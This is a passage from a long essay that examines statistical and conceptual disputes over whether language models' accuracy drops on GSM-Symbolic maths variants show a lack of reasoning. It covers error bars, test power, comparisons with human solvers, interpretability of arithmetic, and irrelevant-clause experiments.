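The choice of formula matters because the result is so close to the threshold. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates the error of each score separately and then combines the errors. This gives a standard error of 3.4 points, so the drop becomes 2.3 standard errors and is significant. The results differ because the usual formula gives a smaller error as a score approaches 100 percent. If luck raised Gemma2-9b's score on the original questions, it also made that score look more precise.

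The pooled version is safer here because it tests the assumption that the two accuracies are equal. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual formula for a single score on simulated data. With 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time.

Both versions ignore the shared templates, which usually makes them understate the evidence. They allow for the chance that the original questions involved easier problems than the variants, though the problems are the same. For Gemma2-9b, the split used earlier for Phi-3.5-mini gives a single answer a variance of about 0.089 from differences between variants of the same template, plus 0.076 from differences in difficulty between templates. Comparing each original question with its own variants removes the differences between templates and lowers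 the standard error from 4.1 to 3.0 points. That is nearly the same as the standard deviation across sets, so treating the original questions as one more set gives a stronger result.

In the re-run by Długosz and colleagues, Gemma2-9b scored much lower than before, but the drop was again 7.9 points. A pooled two-sample test gives a drop of 1.6 standard errors and a p-value of 0.11, while their regression gave a p-value of 0.024. The drop was 2.3 times the re-run's standard deviation across sets, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

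The agreement isn't always this close. Phi-3.5-mini's drop in the re-run was 3.1 standard deviations, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, but the regression gave 0.013. The bootstrapped p-value also reflects the possibility that the drop varies from problem to problem. The standard deviation across sets doesn't fully account for this, so it can make a drop look a little more certain than it is.

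Even when Gemma2-9b's drop is significant, its size is uncertain. With a standard error of 3.0 points, the 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 14 points, so the true drop could be small enough for arithmetic slips to explain, or too large.

### Recounting the models

The next table shows how many models did better on the original questions by more than one and more than two standard deviations. For the five pairs with repeated variant figures, the third row counts only the instruction-tuned model. The last row uses the re-run.

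| | Models | Above one standard deviation | Above two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if nothing differs | 25 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Apple paper | 25 | 20 | 8 |
| Apple paper, repeated figures counted once | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Re-run | 20 | 15 | 9 |

Phi-3-small's drop in the Apple paper is exactly two standard deviations when calculated from the rounded figures, so the true count could be nine instead of eight.

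In the re-run, the regression found a significant drop in eight models, all of them among the nine whose accuracy fell by more than two standard deviations. The ninth is Llama3-8b-instruct, with a p-value of 0.078. Two standard deviations would therefore have been a reasonable rule for readers who had only the published table. A one-standard-deviation rule would have picked out six more models, none of which had a significant drop.

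If the 25 models were independent experiments, we would expect only four results above one standard deviation by chance, and 20 would be practically impossible. But the results aren't independent, because many of the models are related and all of them answered the same original questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that models with similar overall accuracy also tend to do similarly on individual questions.

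In the most extreme case, all 25 models would respond to the questions in the same way. There would then be a 16 percent chance that all of them scored more than one standard deviation higher on the original questions, even if they showed no drop on the next 100 questions.

The models' results are partly correlated. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses a formula from survey statistics for questions that share a template, and the same formula can be applied to models. If any two models' results have a correlation of r, k models provide about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 25 models would provide about as much information as four independent ones (25 / 5.8). The actual correlation could be higher or lower, but 20 of 25 models is much weaker evidence than 20 separate confirmations.

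### Were the original questions unusually easy?

The Apple paper's table also gives each model's score on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. If the 100 original questions were unusually easy, the models should score higher on them than on the full test. On average they did, but only by 0.6 points. Fourteen models scored higher on the 100 questions and 11 scored lower.

The average drop is 5.1 points measured against the 100 original questions and 4.5 points measured against the full test, so an easy selection of questions explains little of it. It explains somewhat more for Gemma2-9b, whose drop shrinks from 7.9 to 6.2 points when measured against its full-test score of 85.3 percent.

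The full-test score can also be compared with the average on the variants, and this comparison barely depends on the score of 87. The full-test score has a standard error of only about 1 point because the test has so many questions. As a measure of accuracy on such problems in general, the average on the variants has a standard error of about 2.8 points, mainly because there are only 100 templates. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 3 points, so the 6.2-point drop is about 2.1 standard errors and just significant.

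This check doesn't completely rule out a lucky selection. The 100 problems might be harder than average but have especially convenient numbers in their original versions, which would make their overall difficulty look normal. This would explain the whole average drop only if the problems were about 4.5 points harder than usual and the original numbers made them about 5 points easier, which would be quite a coincidence.

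### How large a drop the test can detect

A test can miss a real drop. Its power is the chance of a significant result when the real difference has a given size, and researchers often aim for 80 percent. By Miller's formula, this requires a difference of at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For Gemma2-9b, the pooled two-sample test has a standard error of 4.1 points, so it reliably detects only drops of 11 points or more.

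The limit is about 14 points for a model that answers half of the questions correctly and 6 points for one that answers 95 percent correctly. If Gemma2-9b's true drop were 5 points, the two-sample test would detect it only about 23 percent of the time, so a non-significant drop of 5 points is not evidence that the true drop is zero.

The critics found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models, but this doesn't show that those models had no true drop. The average drop in the table was about 5 points, and even if every model had a true drop of that size, a two-sample test would miss most of them.

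Low power also makes the drops that reach significance look larger than they are. With a standard error of 4.1 points, a measured drop has to be at least 8 points to be significant, so a model with a true drop of 5 points can reach significance only if chance adds at least 3 more.

Showing that a model has no meaningful drop requires a different test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which studies small changes in language models' behaviour, sets the largest difference that counts as negligible before the results are known. Researchers can then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

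GPT-4o, for example, lost only 0.1 points. If we use the standard deviation across sets as the standard error, its 95 percent interval runs from a rise of 3.6 points to a drop of 3.8. If we had decided beforehand to ignore drops of up to 2 points, we couldn't conclude from the experiment that GPT-4o's true drop was that small. But the result does make a drop of 6 or 8 points very unlikely.

### A better design

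Adding templates would help much more than adding variants of the same ones. Qiu ran a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, on GSM-Symbolic questions, including those with extra clauses, and then drew many tests of 100 questions from the results. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when each question came from a different template, 3.9 with 50 templates, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10.

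Differences between templates explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the model solved a question, so another variant of the same template added little information. The Apple team made the templates with extra clauses from the same 100 original questions, so those templates can't substitute for new problems either.

The analysis should also be paired, comparing each original question with its own variants, and pairing works best when combined with averaging. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark paper, gives a rule for paired comparisons in which the smallest detectable difference grows with the square root of the share of questions where the two results differ. Gemma2-9b would get different results on two versions of the same problem about 18 percent of the time. With only one variant for each of the 100 original questions, a paired test at the 95 percent level would reliably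 detect drops of about 12 points or more, no better than the two-sample test. Averaging over 50 variants of each question lowers this threshold to about 8.5 points.

The remaining weakness is that each template has only one original question. Asking it again under greedy decoding doesn't help, because the model gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against reducing randomness just to make scores more stable. A model that solves a question in 60 percent of attempts at its normal randomness may always solve it under greedy decoding, which hides that uncertainty. If the normal randomness is kept, researchers can ask each question several times and average the results.

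Wang shows how much this can help when comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. With typical models and one answer per task, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers the threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Repeated answers still can't show whether the original question has unusually convenient numbers. To test that, researchers could write several close versions of the original, with new names and numbers of about the same size, and compare them with versions that have larger numbers. A drop in accuracy between the two groups would measure the effect of larger numbers. If the model did better on the original than on the close versions, a leak would be a more likely explanation, though the measure would still be noisy for each template because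 it relies on a single original question.

Miller's sample-size formula can estimate how many templates such a test would need. For 80 percent power at the 95 percent level, the number is

n = 7.85 × V / d²

where d is the drop to be detected and V is the variance of the measured drop from template to template. Part of V comes from differences between versions of the same problem, for which we can use Gemma2-9b's value of 0.089 for a single answer. The true drop probably also varies between problems. The table assumes a standard deviation of 15 points for this, which adds 0.0225 to V. Each version gets one answer.

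| Versions of each problem | Templates for a 5-point drop | Templates for a 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 original, 1 variant | 630 | 1,760 |
| 1 original, 50 variants | 360 | 990 |
| 10 close versions, 10 with larger numbers | 130 | 350 |

The last design looks practical. It needs about 7,000 questions to detect a 3-point drop, not many more than the 5,000 variants in the original experiment. Making 350 templates is more work, but GSM8K has enough test questions, and Yang and colleagues have already made 250 templates from its training questions.

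This result assumes that the true drop varies by 15 points between problems, which a pilot study would have to check. If it varied by 30 points, the last design would need about 940 templates to detect an average drop of 3 points. Writing more versions of each problem would then hardly help, because most of the uncertainty would come from the choice of problems.

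## How steady a reasoner's answers should be

A bigger test would measure the drop more precisely, but Mirzadeh and colleagues doubt that the statistics used by their critics, Ivanova and colleagues, suit the question. In Appendix B of the published paper, they write that the two teams hold a "fundamentally different philosophical view of reasoning". Ivanova and colleagues treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a solver who truly understands a question should get it right every time.

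### The ideal reasoner

The argument concerns the variants in which only the names change, because their arithmetic is the same as in the original questions. If o is an original question and x is a renamed version of it, Mirzadeh and colleagues expect a true reasoner to meet two conditions:

P(x correct, given o correct) = 1

P(x correct, given o incorrect) = 0

If a solver reasons, changing Sophie's name to Olivia should not affect whether it can work out how many balls her tube held. Its score on every renamed set would then equal its score on the original questions, and the standard deviation across sets would be zero.

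They compare this to a student who can do all grade-school maths but no high-school maths. On a test with ten questions of each kind, the student always scores 10 out of 20. If each answer were a fair coin toss, the expected score would also be 10, but the variance would be 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, so scores of 8 or 12 would be common.

Unlike this student, Gemma2-9b failed some renamed versions of questions that it had originally solved, as plots by Mirzadeh and colleagues show. They report a similar pattern for other models. The plots also show that the model's success rate differs from question to question, so a coin with the same weight for every question describes it poorly too. Ivanova and colleagues had said much the same when they wished for a separate probability for each template.

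Mirzadeh and colleagues leave readers to choose between the two sets of assumptions. They concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly in the first version.

### Questions in between

The student analogy works because the student gets each question either always right or always wrong. Suppose instead that a solver always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right and the same 10 wrong, whatever the names, but solves only half of the possible versions of each of the other 10.

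This solver typically gets 85 of the original questions right, the 80 certain ones and 5 of the uncertain ones. When the names change, it misses about half of those 5, so it solves only 82.5 of the 85 again, or 97 percent. It also gains about 2.5 of the 15 it missed before. Its average stays at 85, but it breaks both conditions.

The table compares this solver with three others that have the same average score.

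| Solver | Standard deviation across sets | Renamed version right, if original right (%) | Renamed version right, if original wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 uncertain questions | 1.6 | 97 | 17 |
| 30 uncertain questions | 2.7 | 91 | 50 |
| Same coin for every question | 3.6 | 85 | 85 |

The standard deviation also gives a lower limit on how many questions are uncertain for a real model. A question adds the most variance to the score, 0.25, when the model solves half of its versions. Gemma2-9b's variance on the ordinary variants is 2.99², or 8.9, so at least 36 of the 100 questions are uncertain. For GPT-4o the minimum is 14. The ordinary variants have new numbers as well as new names, so some of this uncertainty may come from arithmetic. Still, 36 questions is a lot for school maths, and Mirzadeh and colleagues have reason to find the variation noteworthy.

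But this argument makes the accuracy drop almost irrelevant. An ideal reasoner that had solved a question would never miss it when only the names changed, so a single miss would show that a model isn't ideal. Llama3-8b-instruct had no drop, but its scores varied between sets about as much as Gemma2-9b's, so the two models do about equally badly if variation is the evidence.

The argument doesn't justify the one-sample t-test either. The test treats the original score as exact, which would be correct only for an ideal reasoner. It can therefore reject the claim that Gemma2-9b is an ideal reasoner, which nobody in this debate makes, but it can't show how much accuracy a real model loses.

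The variation is also compatible with a model that reasons, but unreliably. Under greedy decoding, if a model fails only when Sophie becomes Olivia, the new name must have caused the failure, but the model may already have been close to failing. Suppose it gave the right next step a probability of 51 percent and a wrong one 49 percent. Greedy decoding would always pick the right step, yet almost any small change to the text could make the wrong step more probable.

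Researchers could test this by asking the model the original question and the renamed versions many times each, at its normal level of randomness. If it solved both in 60 percent of attempts, it would be unreliable, but changing the names wouldn't matter. If it solved the original every time and the renamed versions only 60 percent of the time, something about the original must be helping it, and memorization would be a likely explanation.

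### How steady people are

In a footnote, Mirzadeh and colleagues admit that people's answers vary too, but they believe the variation is extremely small on such simple questions, especially when people can write down their working. They cite no measurements of this variation. Psychologists have tested people on problems that differ only on the surface, though usually with a few versions of each problem instead of fifty.

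Some changes to how a question is presented don't affect people's accuracy. *Individual differences in solving arithmetic word problems* reports an experiment in which 36 people solved one set of word problems presented alone and another set within a short story, and got about 95 percent right in both cases. They answered in less than a second on average, so haste may explain many of their mistakes.

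Changing a number can have a larger effect. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) asked 400 children who sold goods in Delhi markets to work out the cost of an imaginary sale of their own goods, first at the usual price and then at a different one. Changing the price lowered the share of correct answers from 96 to 88 percent, even though the children could correct themselves. The standard error was about 2 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

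This is about the size of Gemma2-9b's drop, and changing the price is similar to putting a new number in a template. The children probably did better at their usual price because they had more practice with it and less new information to remember. We could call that reliance on familiar patterns, but almost nine in ten got the new price right, and it would be odd to conclude that the children who made mistakes couldn't reason about prices.

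The cover story can have an even larger effect. Gros, Sander and Thibaut (2019), in *When masters of abstraction run into a concrete wall*, wrote pairs of problems that can be solved with the same single subtraction. In one problem, Paul has 14 marbles, some red and the rest blue. Jolene has as many blue marbles as Paul, and two fewer green marbles than he has red ones. In the other, Sofia and Fred set off at the same time. Sofia arrives at 14:00, and Fred's trip is two hours shorter. Both answers come from 14 − 2 = 12, so Jolene has 12 marbles and Fred arrives at 12:00.

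The participants saw this solution and only had to decide whether it was right or whether the problem had no solution. The first group was 85 adults who had been to university. The second was 25 science students at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, which admits about 2 percent of those who take its entrance exam. The table shows their results alongside those of the other two studies.

| People | Change to the problem | Easier or familiar version, correct (%) | Changed version, correct (%) |
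|---|---|---|---|
| 36 people | Placed in a short story | 95 | 96 |
| 400 working children | Different price | 96 | 88 |
| 85 adults | Marbles, prices or weights instead of times, heights or floors | 81 | 47 |
| 25 elite science students | The same | 95 | 76 |

Gros and colleagues think people picture marbles as groups to add together, so they look for the number of blue ones, which the problem doesn't give. When the problem is about a trip, people picture a timeline, on which the answer is easy to see. Only 9 of the 25 science students made no mistakes on the six solvable problems.

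The comparison with language models has limits. Gros and colleagues chose stories that they expected to mislead people, while the Apple team changed names and numbers without meaning to mislead anyone. Half of the problems in the experiment had no solution, which also made "no solution" a more tempting answer. Still, the results show that people who can subtract 2 from 14 may not recognize when a problem calls for it.

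People also match patterns when they solve word problems. *Word problems*, a review of what makes them difficult, gives the example of a bottle of olive oil that costs 7 at a grocery store, "2 more" than at the supermarket. The supermarket price is 5, but students who link the word "more" with addition will answer 9. The review calls this direct translation and finds it mainly among weaker students. Stronger ones tend to picture the situation before choosing the operation. *Word Problem Solving in Contemporary Math Education* reports an experiment with 80 pupils in which the average score fell from 3.60 to 2.96 when the wording suggested the wrong operation.

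Mirzadeh and colleagues may still be right about new names. An adult with pencil and paper may well solve almost every renamed version of Sophie's problem, though no study here measured that. But the models' accuracy fell much more on Mirzadeh and colleagues' variants with new numbers than on those with only new names, and people don't reliably pass tests with new numbers either.

### Competence and performance

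The market children's results depended heavily on how the researchers tested them. In real sales to undercover buyers, Banerjee and colleagues found that 96 to 99 percent of the Delhi children calculated the amount correctly by their second try. On a written test, only 15 percent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. Schoolchildren who didn't work in markets did better at the division (56 percent), but only 51 to 69 percent of them got the amounts right in a pretend market, even with pen and paper and no time limit. Anyone who saw only the written test would badly underestimate the working children's arithmetic.

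Psychologists describe such cases using the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is the underlying knowledge or ability, and performance, which is what someone does with it on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), give the example of a student who lacks the competence but passes by cheating, and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. They argue that language model researchers mostly worry about the first kind of error, where a good score hides a lack of competence, and rarely about the second.

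In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argues, as summarized in *Just aware enough* (2026), that a fair comparison has to account for the machine's particular constraints. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while models may get only the question. Researchers can make mistakes by inferring human abilities from a model's output, or by holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet either.

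Measurements of people have the same problem. *H-ARC* (2024), which tested people on abstract puzzles, warns that its average scores show what a paid online worker typically does at a given rate of pay. With better pay or more time pressure, the averages could differ.

The ideal-reasoner argument is an inference from imperfect performance to a lack of competence. Mirzadeh and colleagues partly acknowledge the gap between the two when they say that their argument leaves out arithmetic mistakes and overlooked information. If a model can overlook a number and still be reasoning, inconsistent answers don't settle whether it is reasoning.

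Researchers can also use the distinction to excuse any failure. To use it properly, they should name the constraint, remove it and check whether the model recovers. Długosz and colleagues did this by letting the models write code instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, and Phi-2 recovered. But models failed the Alice riddle even though they had the basic skills it needs.

### How models add and combine facts

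Researchers can also look inside a model instead of judging it only by its answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four open models complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. One of them, Llama3-8b, is also in the Apple paper.

To find which components mattered, the team ran the model on one sum, replaced a single component's output with its output for a different sum, and measured how much the answer shifted. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

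Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each neuron makes answers that fit its pattern slightly more probable. For 226 − 68, many of these small effects combine to raise the probability of 158. When the team switched off all the neurons for one type of pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, while accuracy on other problems fell less.

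Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb. It's more general than a memorised list of sums, but unlike the column method, it isn't a single procedure that works for all numbers. When the model got a sum wrong, it still had matching neurons, but they gave the right answer too little support.

This helps explain why a model's accuracy could change with the numbers even if it always chose the right steps. It is a form of pattern matching, but it differs from the kind Mirzadeh and colleagues describe because the neurons match properties of numbers rather than whole problems. The finding is limited because the team defined the types of pattern themselves and studied only models that read a number such as 226 as one token. A model that reads each digit separately might calculate differently.

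*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

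The model has evidently memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, as most people have, but it uses this fact as part of a more general skill, even in text that looks nothing like a sum. The same internal feature became active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

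When the model was asked how it had found 95, its written explanation described the column method, carrying the 1. That didn't match the computation researchers observed inside the model. A neat solution to a word problem is therefore weak evidence of how the model chose its answer, whether it is cited to show reasoning or pattern matching.

Lindsey and colleagues found something closer to logical steps when they gave a model the
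 sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to complete. Before answering "Austin", the model activated features for Texas. When the team suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model was using the state as an intermediate step. It also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which the team calls a shortcut. The two routes worked in parallel, and the answer alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

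This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that models only imitate solutions, but it's a small sample. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they present are the successes, and even in those they say they see only a fraction of what happens in the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding one short prompt takes a few hours of human work. The two examples, naming the capital of Texas and adding two small numbers, are also not school maths problems with several steps.

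Newer work has begun to connect sums with word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes how Cheng and colleagues found that models first build an abstract representation of the operation a word problem needs and then carry it out, which supports the separation between choosing the steps and doing the arithmetic. It also describes an earlier circuit that could handle sums in simple text but failed on word problems and code, so models seem to need extra machinery for those. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that a skill is more likely to carry over from one format to another if the same parts of a model handle both. Researchers could test the pattern-matching view more directly by looking for this overlap between an original question and its variants than by collecting another accuracy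 score.

### Reasoning in degrees

These results fit a view between the two sides. Nikankin and colleagues place the models' method for arithmetic "somewhere in the middle" between a robust algorithm and memorisation. Nezhurina and colleagues take a similar position on word problems, calling larger models' reasoning real but fragile. On this view, a model can build reasoning out of learned patterns, and it reasons better the further those patterns apply beyond familiar cases.

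According to the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, whose definition of a capability *Just aware enough* summarises, a model can do something if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it tries, and its success isn't a coincidence. Memorised answers don't count. This definition allows for degrees, because reliability has no natural cut-off and a solver can be reliable on one kind of problem but not on another. Phi-3-mini, for example, solves the ordinary variants fairly reliably but those with two extra clauses only sometimes.

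One objection is that no collection of rules of thumb, however large, amounts to a method. The column method works for numbers of any length, including ones nobody has ever added. Nikankin and colleagues see the reliance on rules of thumb as a weakness of the models they studied, and suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to how developers design and train models. Mirzadeh and colleagues could raise the same objection about word problems, since a reasoner should be able to apply known steps to any number of new cases.

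The objection is strongest for sums that a model does in one go. The column method also relies on memorised facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15, but its rule for combining them makes it general. A model that writes out its steps can likewise use small sums it has learned as parts of a longer calculation. Models may differ in whether they have learned the general rule or only many examples of it, and one modest accuracy drop isn't enough to tell which a particular model has learned.

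A second worry is that the view fits any result, because every score between 0 and 100 percent corresponds to some degree of reasoning. To avoid this, its supporters have to say in advance where they expect a model to fail. Longer calculations and unfamiliar situations should cause more mistakes, and removing those difficulties should reduce them. It would count against the view if a model handled long, unfamiliar problems well but regularly failed an easy one because of an irrelevant remark.

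## Whether irrelevant details give stronger evidence

In the Apple experiment, adding an irrelevant remark made many models fail easy problems, and accuracy fell much further than chance could explain. The dispute here is more about what these mistakes mean than about statistics.

### The kiwi problem

Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement to their templates that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They call the resulting test GSM-NoOp, for "no operation", because the solver should do nothing with the statement. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

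| Model | Ordinary variants (%) | With an irrelevant clause (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

All three models did better on questions with two extra clauses that they had to use than on questions with irrelevant details. Leaked questions and larger numbers are also unlikely to explain the losses in the table, because both columns come from new questions based on the same templates.

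The ICLR Blogposts critique found that all 25 models did significantly worse on questions with irrelevant details than on the original questions, and the Wilcoxon test gave its lowest possible p-value for both groups of seven models. Even o1-preview scored 18.6 points lower than on the original questions, a drop of 4.4 standard errors by the pooled two-sample test.

### Worked examples that didn't help

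In one follow-up, Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight easy examples in the prompt with eight solved variants of the same question, none of which contained the irrelevant clause, so the model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. Several models did no better than before, although some that were weaker on ordinary questions improved a lot.

In another follow-up, the eight examples came from other GSM-NoOp questions, and each solution left out the irrelevant detail. Llama3-8b's accuracy stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that neither changing the prompt nor further training will easily fix the problem.

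Ivanova and colleagues point out that these results might mean the models are bad at matching patterns, at least within a prompt. A model that answered by resemblance should have copied the eight near-perfect matches in its prompt. Mirzadeh and colleagues could reply that the pattern comes from training. They suspect that the models had seen many problems in which a remark like the one about small kiwis called for subtraction, and they report that models often multiply when a problem contains the word "discount", whatever the context.

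Examples helped more in earlier research. *GSM-IC*, a 2023 test by Shi and colleagues, also added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K questions. According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), worked examples that contained irrelevant context made models more robust on that test.

### Is the detail really irrelevant?

A solver who uses the detail isn't necessarily reasoning badly. People who write maths problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a solver might assume that the small kiwis matter, perhaps because Oliver would throw them away. If a model did this, it understood the problem but guessed wrong about what the questioner wanted.

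How convincing this evidence is depends on the added clause. In another GSM-NoOp question, a loaf of sourdough costs $9 and a muffin costs $3, and the solver has to say how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. That reading is defensible because the question's odd wording makes the donation sound like a condition.

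The answer o1-preview gave to a question about school supplies is harder to defend. Liam's purchases come to $291, and the question is how much he should pay now, assuming that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The model took 10 percent off and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year.

People can disagree with the answer key too. For *QuestBench* (2025), researchers asked annotators to solve problems from GSM-Plus, an earlier test, that contained irrelevant details. They discarded any problem that the annotators found ambiguous or answered differently from the key, though some of those problems may have contained errors.

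The second follow-up is the best evidence against the ambiguity objection. After seeing eight solutions that left out irrelevant details, a solver should have realised that it could ignore them. However, the two models that Mirzadeh and colleagues discuss are both small and may be poor at learning from examples. The first follow-up is weaker evidence, because the irrelevant clause was the only new element in the question and may therefore have looked more important. Ivanova and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by telling the model that some of the information might not be relevant.

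### The audit of irrelevant clauses

The team that re-ran the experiment in March 2026 tested the ambiguity objection on GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released GSM-NoOp, so the team had Opus write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 ordinary variants, which produced 945 usable questions. Accuracy on these questions fell about as much as in the original experiment.

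The team then used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to check whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and it classified only 117 of the 945 that way. On the questions with those clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. The team concluded that the models had reasonably used details that might matter.

This makes it very unlikely that GPT-4o loses 30 points whenever a question contains something irrelevant. But 117 questions are too few to rule out a smaller effect. If a model solves 95 percent of them, its score has a standard error of about 2 points, so a measured loss of 2 points is compatible with a true loss of about 6. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, since some questions share a template.

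The audit is also uncertain. Opus judged the clauses too and kept 36 percent of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 percent. The two models' agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.32, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the losses were indistinguishable from zero with either selection, which helps the team's case.

A more serious problem is that language models chose the questions. If a clause leads one model into a wrong calculation, another model is likely to label it ambiguous, so the audit may have selected details that models easily ignore. GPT-5.5 was right to reject a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, since that changes the total. But it accepted a remark about unpaid days off in an earlier month and rejected one that some items had been on sale for €12 last month, which is just as irrelevant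 if the question asks for today's price.

Human judges who hadn't seen the models' answers would make a better filter. They would also need the original clauses to tell how many were ambiguous.

### Neutral clauses with the same numbers

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They also had to recreate GSM-NoOp. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person picked one that didn't affect the answer but was plausible enough to distract a solver.

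For comparison, the researchers wrote neutral clauses that mention the same numbers without suggesting a calculation, and kept the questions the same length. They also wrote neutral clauses without digits. The table shows how many points three open models, writing out their steps, lost compared with the ordinary variants.

| Model | Neutral clause, no digits | Neutral clause, same numbers | Irrelevant clause | Extra clause that the solver must use |
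|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 | 4.0 |

The neutral clauses without digits made almost no difference to accuracy, so extra text alone isn't the problem. Adding numbers to them lowered accuracy by a few points, but the irrelevant clauses lowered it much more. The models evidently respond to what a clause seems to mean, which is evidence against the crudest version of pattern matching, in which a model uses every number in the question.

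Ambiguity could explain part of the loss from the irrelevant clauses, since the researchers deliberately chose tempting ones. It less naturally explains the 2 to 8 points that the models lost when a number appeared in a neutral description. That loss looks more like fragility, though it is much smaller than the loss in the Apple paper.

Qu and Gomes also looked for the point at which Llama-3.3-70B goes wrong. They divided its work on a problem into four stages: removing the story, planning the operations, filling in the numbers and calculating. They took 346 pairs of questions in which the model had solved the version with a neutral clause but failed the one with an irrelevant clause. They then replaced the model's internal representation of the failed question with that of the solved one, at one layer at a time.

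This had its full effect on the answer up to layer 22 of 80, but almost none by layer 36. The model's wrong plan therefore became fixed between those layers, before the model filled in the numbers.

The researchers then identified 134 attention heads that counteract the distracting clause. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of the text to another. When the researchers doubled the output of these 134 heads, the model solved 51 percent of the questions it had failed. Doubling a similar number of randomly chosen heads outside the planning layers led it to solve 19 percent, so it must have come close to solving some of the questions already. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also links such errors to attention, reporting that a small Qwen reasoning model directed much more attention to distracting text when it answered incorrectly.

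Qu and Gomes see this as a failure of one stage in an otherwise orderly process, not as a general breakdown of reasoning. Their evidence doesn't settle the question of ambiguity, though, because a solver who decided that Oliver's small kiwis shouldn't count would also plan a subtraction. An error at the planning stage could therefore be a misunderstanding or a deliberate choice.

### Details that cannot affect the answer

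Another way to avoid ambiguity is to generate problems from a network of quantities, so that the extra details cannot affect the answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested larger numbers, did this in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* In one of their simplest problems, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets. The question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. The answer is 4, and the Engineering Campus is irrelevant.

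On problems with five steps, the team increased the number of irrelevant details from 1 to 15. The share of Grok-3-Beta's solutions in which every step was correct fell from 43 to 19 percent, and GPT-4.1's share fell from 26 to 2 percent. This measure is strict, since a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Final-answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high. Fifteen extra details make a problem much longer, so some of the decline may come from having more to keep track of.

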